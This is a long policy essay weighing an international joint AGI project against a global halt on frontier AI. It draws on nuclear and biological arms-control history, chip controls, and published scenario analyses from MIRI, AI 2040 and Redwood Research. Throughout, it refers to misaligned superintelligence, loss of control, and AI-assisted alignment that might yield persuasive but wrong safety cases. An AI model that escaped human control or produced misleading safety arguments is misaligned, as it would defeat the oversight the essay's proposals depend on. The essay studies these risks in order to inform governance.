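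An early halt would leave such states with fewer chips, since 0.5% of today's compute is far less than 0.5% of the compute projected for 2029 in the scenario. Another reason to sign soon is that, according to Scher and colleagues, large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they come to see AI as a source of power. However, Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is already higher than the 500,000 in the scenario, though those chips presumably have many owners and would be hard to bring together unnoticed.

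Supporters of a halt can also argue that a state that cheated and built AI of roughly human ability would still need robots, weapons and more chip factories to conquer anyone. These would be conspicuous in a world that had stopped building advanced AI, and other countries could attack them. This argument fails if a superintelligence could win without much industry.

Hard alignment reduces the value of the joint project's lead. If the project could not trust its most capable systems, it could not safely use them against a covert rival, even if they were far more advanced than the rival's. Weaker models might still help by defending computer networks or searching for signs of secret AGI work.

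A pessimistic government would also have little reason to cheat, because it would expect to lose control of whatever it built. The danger would come from a government that thought the pessimists were wrong, and might also come from one that wrongly suspected its partner of cheating. Scher and colleagues think leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

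### What there would be to steal

A covert project could make up for its lack of compute by stealing a finished model. Under a halt, this would only bring it level with everyone else, but a model stolen from a joint project could give it years of progress. With a small share of the world's chips, the thief could not match the joint project's pace for long. But if the joint project had paused because the next step looked too dangerous, the thief could overtake it by taking that step.

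MacAskill's larger training runs would therefore increase both the project's lead and the value of stealing its weights. He wants very strong security partly because a country outside the project might steal the weights and carelessly build more advanced systems with them. Providing that security would be a huge task. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) investigated what it would take to protect an American project, and had to cover its buildings, staff, energy supply and networks, as well as the companies that supply its hardware and software.

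Keeping research methods secret would help against states that stay outside or cheat, but it would make outside criticism harder. A member of the AI Futures Project has roughly estimated this trade-off for the slowdown in *AI 2040*, counting both stolen weights and leaked methods.

| Policy | New progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
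| Publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
| Let a closed group of auditors release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep almost everything secret | 7% | 0% |

The AI Futures Project prefers openness, and would limit the damage by slowing research on new methods and relying more on compute, which is harder to steal. A joint project would face the same choice between secrecy and outside criticism. Researchers under a halt could publish much more freely, but would still have to withhold safety methods that also made models more capable.

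A successful theft would also make the ban harder to enforce. MIRI's treaty mostly limits training, because MIRI wants to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, MIRI says, governments also have to control what people run on their chips, which requires more intrusive inspections. The joint project would build such systems, and if one were stolen, inspectors everywhere would have to look for copies of it.

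### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments announced nothing in late 2026 that came close to either proposal. At a meeting in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that Beijing calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" and the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two countries are discussing limits on superintelligence as supporters of a halt understand the term.

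On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The two governments had promised a round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

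Six days later the United States tightened its chip controls. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because Chinese companies could use them through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that AI had "some bad elements", but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to stifle AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, though he has mostly talked about sharing it with developing countries.

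Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's foreign ministry was vaguer, speaking of keeping AI under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. In 2024 Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding with Joe Biden about the use of nuclear weapons.

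The incident channel comes closest to the first steps that MIRI's drafters suggest, but it is for incidents, whereas they want warnings before large training runs. It will work only if somebody notices an incident, which OpenAI failed to do in July, and the government is willing to admit it.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the expected topics. The chip controls are likely to keep causing friction. A halt would need the United States and China to jointly impose similar controls on everyone else, but for now the United States is imposing them on China. The current controls may preserve the lead that an American-led joint project would depend on, and give China another reason to distrust any treaty the United States proposes.

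## How long a prohibition could last

If the United States and China signed a treaty, it might have to survive forty years of elections, leadership changes and disputes over chips. People who expect alignment to take decades therefore need to know which kind of ban would last longest.

Supporters of a joint project think a ban would last longer if development could legally continue somewhere, such as in their project. AI researchers could work there instead of on a covert project. Member states would get profits and new medicines from it, and would lose them if they left. Supporters of a halt reply that the project would keep producing the knowledge the ban is meant to hold back. If the treaty then broke down, countries would resume racing with better methods and perhaps more chips than when they stopped.

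### The argument of 1946

American officials faced a similar choice after the Second World War. They wanted an international agreement on atomic energy, and the obvious plan was to outlaw atomic bombs and send inspectors to look for them. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had five consultants study the problem. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. After seven weeks, the group unanimously agreed that a ban enforced only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security" (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report).

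Their main reason was that a country developing nuclear power does much of the work of making a bomb. A reactor can produce both heat for electricity and plutonium for weapons. If countries could own such reactors as long as they promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions, and neighbours would suspect it of building weapons. That suspicion would give a government a reason to start a secret programme.

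The consultants also doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

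Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do other research and operate safer reactors under licence. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because any mine outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority could also offer scientists interesting work. An agency that only policed "would neither attract nor hold them", the consultants say in a chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

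The consultants briefly considered something like a global halt. Some people had suggested that governments should bury the whole subject of atomic energy and make further research illegal. The consultants thought there might be a strong case for this if atomic energy had no use except killing. But they believed that enforcing the ban would exhaust any army of inspectors, and that attempts to suppress curiosity had led to inquisitions and the Gestapo.

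Their argument is weaker against a halt on frontier AI, because they were mainly objecting to a ban that let countries carry on a dangerous activity and forbade only its misuse. MIRI's treaty would forbid the activity itself, so a training run above the limit would be a violation whatever its purpose. Their objection still applies to the chips left running existing models, which a government could divert to forbidden training much as it could divert plutonium from a reactor.

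The point about scientists applies more directly, because inspectors who did no AI research might not recognise a new training method. The enforcers of a halt could partly solve this by recruiting inspectors from alignment researchers, who would still be allowed to study existing systems.

### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added sanctions against countries that broke the rules and insisted that no government could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would begin destroying its own bombs only once the system was fully working.

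According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, objected to international control of its domestic facilities, and refused to give up its veto. A Mexican amendment, printed by the United Nations (1946), would have stopped any government from using a veto to obstruct inspections. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report that broadly followed Baruch's proposal, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the report could achieve nothing without Soviet agreement.

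The plan's failure doesn't show whether the Authority would have lasted, because it never existed. In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any version of the plan. The failure is better evidence of what a country that is behind will refuse to sign. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. MacAskill's American-controlled project would make a similar demand of China.

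MIRI's treaty would avoid the Soviet objection by giving China a veto on the executive council. But either of the two countries most able to cheat could then block the council from punishing it, and the other would have to act alone. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto so that no country could block its own punishment.

Barnard and colleagues also overestimated how long their country's lead would last. They wrote that most people expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later.

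### What happened under later treaties

Governments eventually adopted something closer to the system the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to assistance in developing it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members can own reactors and even enrichment plants.

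This has worked better than the consultants' reasoning suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. More than 180 countries have joined the treaty as non-nuclear states, and of these only North Korea has built a bomb after joining. India, Israel and Pakistan have bombs but never joined.

It is hard to say how much the offer of peaceful nuclear energy helped. Most members have never built a nuclear power station, and many were under American or Soviet protection and had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. The offer also helped some countries get a bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea made plutonium in a reactor that it said was for electricity, announced in 2003 that it was leaving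 the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

The 1946 consultants also drew the boundary between safe and dangerous work in the wrong place. They had hoped to "denature" plutonium by leaving in a form of the metal that would spoil it for bombs, so that countries could safely use it in their own reactors. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made of reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a lot of that form. A joint AGI project could make a similar mistake if it licensed outsiders to train models it believed were harmless.

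One new nuclear power in half a century is a good record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for a treaty on superintelligence if a single misaligned system could kill everyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a worse record. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows research on vaccines and other peaceful uses. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes,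 defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

Supporters of a halt can point out that legal research gave the Soviet programme cover and many of its skills. Those who prefer a joint project can reply that this research was under national control, which the consultants had warned against in 1946, and that foreign scientists in the same laboratories might have noticed the hidden work.

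When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. They joined Russia and Japan in setting up a centre in Moscow that paid these scientists to do civilian research. Governments enforcing a halt could do the same for AI researchers. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year. This could keep them away from covert projects without letting them build AGI, though money may not satisfy those who most want to build it.

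### Why AI gets easier to build

The 1946 plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Rich deposits of uranium occur in only a few places, so the Authority could control bombs by controlling mines. Barnard and colleagues said the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They thought any workable system had to rest on facts that would probably stay true for a decade or two.

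Controlling AI chips could become a less effective way to enforce a prohibition as training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use, it will fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Training a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would then take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's treaty would allow outside monitored buildings, could do that in under four weeks at half its full speed.

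Governments could respond by dividing the permitted size of a cluster by three each year. After ten years the limit would be about 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second, which is less than a modern phone can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research so that governments could leave phones and laptops alone.

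The factor of 59,000 probably exaggerates what would happen under a halt. Researchers achieved the threefold yearly gains by running huge numbers of experiments on growing stocks of chips, and a halt would take away most of those chips. Some of the gains also appear only in very large training runs, so they would be little use to someone with 16 H100s. But small improvements would still accumulate over a halt that lasts decades. If research restrictions reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the compute needed would still fall about sixfold in ten years and 240-fold in thirty.

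A joint project would have more trouble with this than a halt would, because it would employ the world's best AI researchers and give them the chips to run experiments. Any method that leaked would make it cheaper for outsiders to build AGI. The project could publish nothing and try to favour methods that work only at great scale, but Los Alamos could not keep its methods secret for even four years. The ban on outsiders would therefore become harder to enforce as the project discovered more.

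### The chance that a deal breaks down

A treaty can also fail because governments stop wanting it. A researcher at the AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. The plan needs about that long, since Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the slowdown would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

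If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of failure within ten years means about a 6.7% chance each year. The first row of the table uses this estimate, and the other rows show how much a more durable treaty would help.

| Chance of failure per decade | Intact after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
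| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

The 50% is one person's judgment, and past arms treaties give only a rough check on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of five more. The Atlantic Council (2026) calls it a "hollow shell" from February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, until it expired in February 2026, so it worked properly for 12 years. PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* describes an earlier treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. It lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, though American officials said Russia had been violating it for at least five of those years. The treaty limiting missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

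These three treaties did somewhat better than the estimate, but they were easier to keep. A country that broke New START would have gained some extra warheads when it already had thousands. A government that broke an AI treaty might hope to dominate the world, and would fear that someone else was about to. How long a treaty lasted also depends on what counts as failure. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for over fifty years, but one of its most important members was violating it from the start.

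The risk may also change over time. It could fall if inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules, or rise as AI became cheaper to build and voters forgot why they had wanted a ban. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the agreement going for as long as necessary may not be practical. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

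A somewhat dangerous sanctioned outlet would still be worth having if it made a ban last much longer. Suppose alignment takes thirty years, and a ban without an outlet has a 50% chance of breaking down in each decade. That ban would have a 12.5% chance of lasting long enough. If an outlet reduced the chance of breakdown to 20% per decade, the ban would have a 51% chance of lasting, and the outlet would be worth the risk if its chance of causing a catastrophe were below about 4.6% a year. If the outlet reduced the chance of breakdown only to 40% per decade, that threshold would fall to about 1.8% a year.

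Supporters of a joint project might reasonably claim that a cautious project could stay below either figure, since it would spend most years studying models it already had. But they have little evidence about how much a legal outlet for AI development would reduce the chance of the treaty breaking down. The 50% estimate is for a deal that would let many companies keep developing AI, which suggests that legal development may do little to prevent a treaty from breaking down.

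The calculation also treats every breakdown as equally bad. A halt that collapsed after ten years would still have given alignment researchers ten years, and they would keep what they had learned. Whether that left the world safer would depend partly on how fast AI progress resumed.

### Dry tinder

Compute that piles up during a slowdown could make the race much faster afterwards. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to the plan in *AI 2040*, under which the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building chips. Companies could use the extra chips to run large models that reason in readable language, instead of smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

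In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Developers could also immediately start using any methods that had been published during the pause but banned as too dangerous.

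Forethought is sceptical of the plan's safeguard, which is each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres. It doubts that a government could detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that the government would choose to. Nuclear deterrence can work without anyone firing, but under this plan a country whose rival had cheated would have to attack, knowing it would lose its own data centres too. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Each country would fall back on stored chips in proportion to what it had before the deal, which would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

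Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, to stop it from rebuilding quickly. Forethought suggests that governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, but this is unlikely to reassure people who expect alignment to be hard.

People who expect alignment to be very hard have less reason to worry that compute will build up during a halt and make a later intelligence explosion faster. Forethought concedes that if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can't make things much worse. The objection is much stronger if the original risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow. *Plan A by AI 2040* also questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger, and suggests that the risk depends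 on how much people know about aligning AI. Still, a slow explosion would give people a chance to notice that something was going wrong and switch the computers off.

The effect of a joint project depends on how many chips it adds. If it only combined the chips that companies already had, it would not increase the total compute available for an intelligence explosion. If the larger training runs MacAskill describes required three to ten times as much compute overall, an intelligence explosion would be roughly two to five times as fast, on the AI Futures Project's estimate.

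The project would also have to decide where to keep the chips. Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, so that no country could gain an advantage by seizing those on its territory. That made sense for bombs, because two countries with equal arsenals may deter each other. Spreading chips evenly would leave countries well placed to race, since each would also have scientists who had learned the same methods in the project. If most of the chips were in the United States instead, there might be less of a race, but the United States could take over the project.

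A halt would avoid most of this if it froze hardware, but MIRI's treaty would track new chips without stopping factories from making them. If the world's stock of chips doubled every two years, it would be 32 times as large after ten years, and an intelligence explosion would then be about 11 times as fast. The stock would probably grow more slowly, since nobody could use new chips to train frontier models. Governments could also close the factories, and the stock would then slowly shrink as chips wore out.

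Forethought leans towards freezing hardware at first while letting developers slowly improve their software. Governments could build more compute later if they decided they needed it, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres and factories that companies had already paid for. The drawback is that better software is easier to steal than chips, and its risks build up over time. At the past rate of progress, ten years of better methods would be equivalent to a 59,000-fold increase in compute, more than the 10,000-fold growth in *AI 2040*.

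## How published scenario analyses rank the options

Governments choosing between a joint project and a halt would have to weigh the risks of misaligned AI, racing, covert projects and broken treaties. Four published analyses try to weigh such risks for AI strategy in general. Two favour something like a halt if alignment is hard and AGI is near, another ranks plans by how much time they gain, and the most recent favours a slowdown with many developers. None of the four ranks a joint project with China.

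### Difficulty and timelines

In December 2024, three researchers compared the strategies they thought lay behind most work on AI governance. Under cooperative development, many developers continue under national and international rules, and the more careful ones use their lead to build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AGI first. Under a global moratorium, governments slow or stop frontier AI development everywhere by controlling compute, and lift the limits once they have adequate safeguards. The moratorium is close to a global halt, though it could be milder or shorter.

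The three researchers scored alignment difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. Present methods are enough at levels 1 to 3, and experimental methods are enough at levels 4 to 7. Levels 8 to 10 need fundamentally new approaches or have no solution. The researchers then asked which strategy would do best depending on how soon AI could fully replace a remote worker, which is roughly when AGI would arrive.

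| Alignment difficulty | AGI within 5 years | AGI in 5 to 20 years | AGI in more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AGI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stricter oversight, or strategic advantage at levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
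| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially if AGI is less than 10 years away | Cooperative development |

The analysis favours strategic advantage when AGI is close and alignment is not too hard. A single government project could react quickly, keep dangerous models out of circulation, and do as much alignment research as it liked on its own systems. It would also start an arms race that would be very difficult to stop. The analysis is inconsistent about whether harder alignment strengthens or weakens the case for this strategy, so the boundaries between its scenarios are rough.

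They are clearer about hard alignment. If AGI is near and nobody can align it, they call further progress a "suicide race", because it makes no difference who wins. But if AGI is more than twenty years away, they would let development continue even when alignment is hard. Researchers might find safer kinds of AI in that time, and campaigning for a moratorium now might use up political support too early. The case for continuing won't reassure anyone who expects AGI soon. *AI 2040*, for example, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene.

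Nobody knows how hard alignment is, which limits the table's usefulness. Even a modest chance that it is hard may be enough to favour a moratorium, because racing when alignment is hard would be much worse than imposing an unnecessary moratorium. Suppose that racing would certainly cause a catastrophe if alignment is hard, and that an unnecessary moratorium would do 5% as much harm. The moratorium is then the better choice if the chance of hard alignment is above about 5%, assuming that the moratorium works. The three researchers warn that a failed one could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than the others.

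Their advice under uncertainty is to start with cooperative development, because governments could later tighten the rules into a moratorium. Changing course after starting a race would be much harder, because other countries would have little reason to trust the leader. This advice is sensible if people find out in time that alignment is hard, but if present methods appear to work until they fail on a superintelligence, the evidence for a moratorium would come too late to act on.

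The comparison also assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts with no preference between them. The table therefore ranks the strategies by how well they would work, and a campaigner would also have to consider whether governments would adopt them. The researchers think cooperative development would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest.

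A joint project fits none of the three categories well. MacAskill's version resembles strategic advantage, because a group of American allies would fund larger training runs to get ahead of China. MAGIC is closer to a moratorium. If China joined a project that went on to build AGI, there would be less racing than under strategic advantage but more development than under a moratorium. The three researchers do not rank that combination.

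### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and rate each for four sources of danger. In the scenario they prefer, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop frontier AI on demand, and later use it to impose a halt that might have to last for decades. In the US National Project, which they base on writing by Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the United States races for global dominance. Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, in which private companies develop AI with little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

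| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No scenario beats the halt on any of the four risks, so it would rank first or joint first however much weight a government gave to each. If the government cared only about authoritarian lock-in, the halt would tie with two others. But the ratings leave out the halt's main disadvantages, which Barnett and Scher list separately: it would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", because somebody would still have to decide what came afterwards. If half the world ignored the halt, the risk of losing control would presumably not be low.

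The US National Project is the scenario most like a joint project. Barnett and Scher credit it with central control over safeguards and with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and a joint project would have both advantages. If China were a member, the risk of war should also be lower. The rating for lock-in might improve too if members could restrain one another.

The likely rating for loss of control is less clear. Barnett and Scher regard losing control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think racing adds to the risk. They would probably still give a "high" rating to a joint project that built superintelligence soon. A project that refused to scale until it had solved alignment might get "low", but it would then be acting much like a halt.

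Their list of what the American project would have to achieve has seven steps: keep its lead, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, and avoid a power grab. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would succeed 21% of the time. A joint project that included every major power would have no foreign rival to outrun, fight or dominate, so it could skip three of the steps and its chance would rise to 41%.

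Those figures are invented, and 80% is far too high a chance of avoiding misalignment if alignment is hard. If that chance were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, the American project would succeed 2.6% of the time and the joint project 5.1%. Sharing the project would still about double its chances, but almost all the remaining danger would come from misalignment, which international cooperation does not remove.

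### Plans ordered by the time they buy

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out five plans (A to E) for different levels of political will. They range from strong international cooperation to very little support from anyone, and the time available for safety work shrinks as support falls.

The last column of the table below, which is not his, shows how much alignment research would have to speed up if the work would take thirty years at today's pace.

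| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperating internationally | 10 years | 3 times |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 times |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 40 to 180 times |

Under Plan C, the company would hurry to hand the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company would do what it could with a limited share of the compute.

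Greenblatt's ordering is a guide to what safety researchers should do as circumstances worsen. It gives little help in choosing between a joint project and a halt, since both need roughly the political will of Plan A. It does show how much depends on AI systems doing alignment research. Even the best plan provides only ten years, a third of the time needed in this example, so it would fall well short without their help. A halt could in principle last thirty years and would not need AI to speed up the research.

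### A slowdown with many developers

*AI 2040* uses a similar set of letters and adds one for a shutdown. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long review of the scenario and the arguments about it, summarises the choices:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down.
- Plan B: the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
- Plan C: the leading developer spends its lead on safety.
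- Plan D: everyone races to superintelligence.
- Plan S: governments shut it all down.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would audit data centres and jointly control the supply of new chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's linchpin. The regime would regulate developers rather than replace them. Axios quotes the plan's goal as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

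Like a joint project, Plan A would have a treaty and inspectors, but it would preserve competition. One of the scenario's authors argues that if companies had to publish their research, anyone with enough money could buy chips and catch up. Frontier AI would then come to resemble the car or telecoms industry, with many suppliers in many countries, which would make it harder for one company or government to seize power. Companies could also test their rivals' systems, as could independent auditors, and this author would give up several years of delay for the better decisions regulators could then make.

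With many developers, each country could have its own regulator instead of relying on a single world regulator. Because governments could see each other's rules, they could negotiate until the rules matched. In a joint project, one board would make these decisions, and the project's members would have to trust what it told them about secret models.

Publication would weaken the incentive to do both safety and capabilities research, because competitors could copy the results. The same author suggests paying companies for alignment work or giving them temporary patents on safety methods. A joint project would have less of this problem because it could assign people to alignment work.

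A sceptical reader has imagined how national regulators might struggle. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset it used to make its AI more pleasant to use, and India's regulator, known to be lenient, seems to have approved it. Academics start to suspect that the model has also become cleverer, although standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague to show exactly what the company did. They write to the American regulator, which is already dealing with complaints about bias in a European model, persuasion by a Brazilian one, and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the most permissive regulator determines how fast AI advances. The treaty's limits on compute would still apply, but companies could still make many small improvements in software.

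Another reader, commenting on *AI 2040*, asks why the scenario never has the American government take over the AI companies. He doubts that the United States could keep a deal with China while leaving superintelligence in private hands, and thinks politicians would compete to propose the simplest and most drastic solution. If both governments took over their companies, they would be much closer to a joint project than Plan A intends. It would be useful to know how the AI Futures Project would compare that outcome with private competition under a treaty.

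### One author's odds

The author who defends having many developers has also estimated the chance of a "great future" under three conditions.

| What happens | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year Plan A | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown | 50% |
| No slowdown (Plan D) | 20% |

The crude slowdown relies on strict compute limits and makes no exception for safety research, because regulators can't tell it apart from capabilities work. Plan A and the crude slowdown both last ten years, so more than half of Plan A's improvement over racing (45 of the 75 percentage points) comes from how well people use the time.

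He gives three ways to use it well. Developers should let AI systems do as much alignment research as is safe. They should study the kinds of AI they will eventually have to align, since a long pause before researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 might have produced safety methods useless for today's models. They should also accept a "safety tax" by choosing safer but less efficient designs and making up the loss with extra compute.

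This author says that aligning AI well enough to avoid the worst outcomes could take hundreds or even thousands of years of work at human speed. To fit 100 to 1,000 years of research into ten, AI would have to speed it up 10 to 100 times, which he thinks is possible. If it is not, even a fifty-year halt might be much too short, unless people became better at the research in some other way.

The 95% applies only if the plan goes as well as it does in the scenario, so it doesn't include a colleague's estimate that such a deal has a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years. If a failed Plan A were as bad as no slowdown, a 50% chance of success would give 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%, which is still better than a crude slowdown that was certain to hold. Plan A would stay ahead as long as its chance of success was above 40%.

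But if Plan A failed, the result could be worse than never slowing down, because the world would have built up so much compute in the meantime. If a failed Plan A left only a 5% chance of a great future, a Plan A with an even chance of success would give a 50% chance overall, the same as the crude slowdown.

These numbers don't apply to MIRI's proposal, because the crude slowdown ends after ten years and makes no exceptions, while MIRI's treaty has no fixed end and allows some exceptions for safety research. The author thinks Plan S is worse than Plan A, mainly because a shutdown would eventually break down, but he hasn't given Plan S a percentage.

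According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project has two general objections to Plan S, that governments would be hard to persuade and that the plan would be unstable. The group therefore prefers to keep AI advancing and share the proceeds. In *AI 2040*, average wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, and governments pay people a rapidly rising dividend. A halt could not offer voters anything comparable. The dividend might well keep a treaty popular, but it would also give voters a reason to resist if regulators later decided that AI had to stop.

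### How supporters of a halt responded

Nate Soares of MIRI called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. In comments reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people who rely on AI to help with alignment will probably "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest answer would be that modern methods can't produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it.

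If Soares is right, the speed-up from AI could be harmful. A hundred times as much research would make a wrong safety argument more detailed and persuasive, so regulators would find the error harder to notice. The AI Futures Project includes this danger in one branch of its scenario, where regulators approve flawed safety cases, but it thinks open publication and many independent critics would catch most of them.

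Soares still sees some hope in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance of working. The author who gave the 95% estimate considers a similar approach in case alignment turns out to be intractable. Developers could build somewhat better AI, gather evidence of misalignment, and use that evidence to get a more stable halt. A joint project could make the same switch, but its members would have to give up a project they owned, whereas the treaty behind Plan A would have to restrain dozens of companies that had grown rich from AI.

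Some critics worry more about the research Plan A would allow. The plan would regulate large data centres but require AI research to be public, so somebody might publish a method that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow such discoveries, because no company could keep one to itself and profit from it. One critic replies that researchers have often shared their best ideas freely. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The plan would also try to slow research on new methods directly, but it would not penalise people for sharing them. MIRI's treaty would restrict the research itself.

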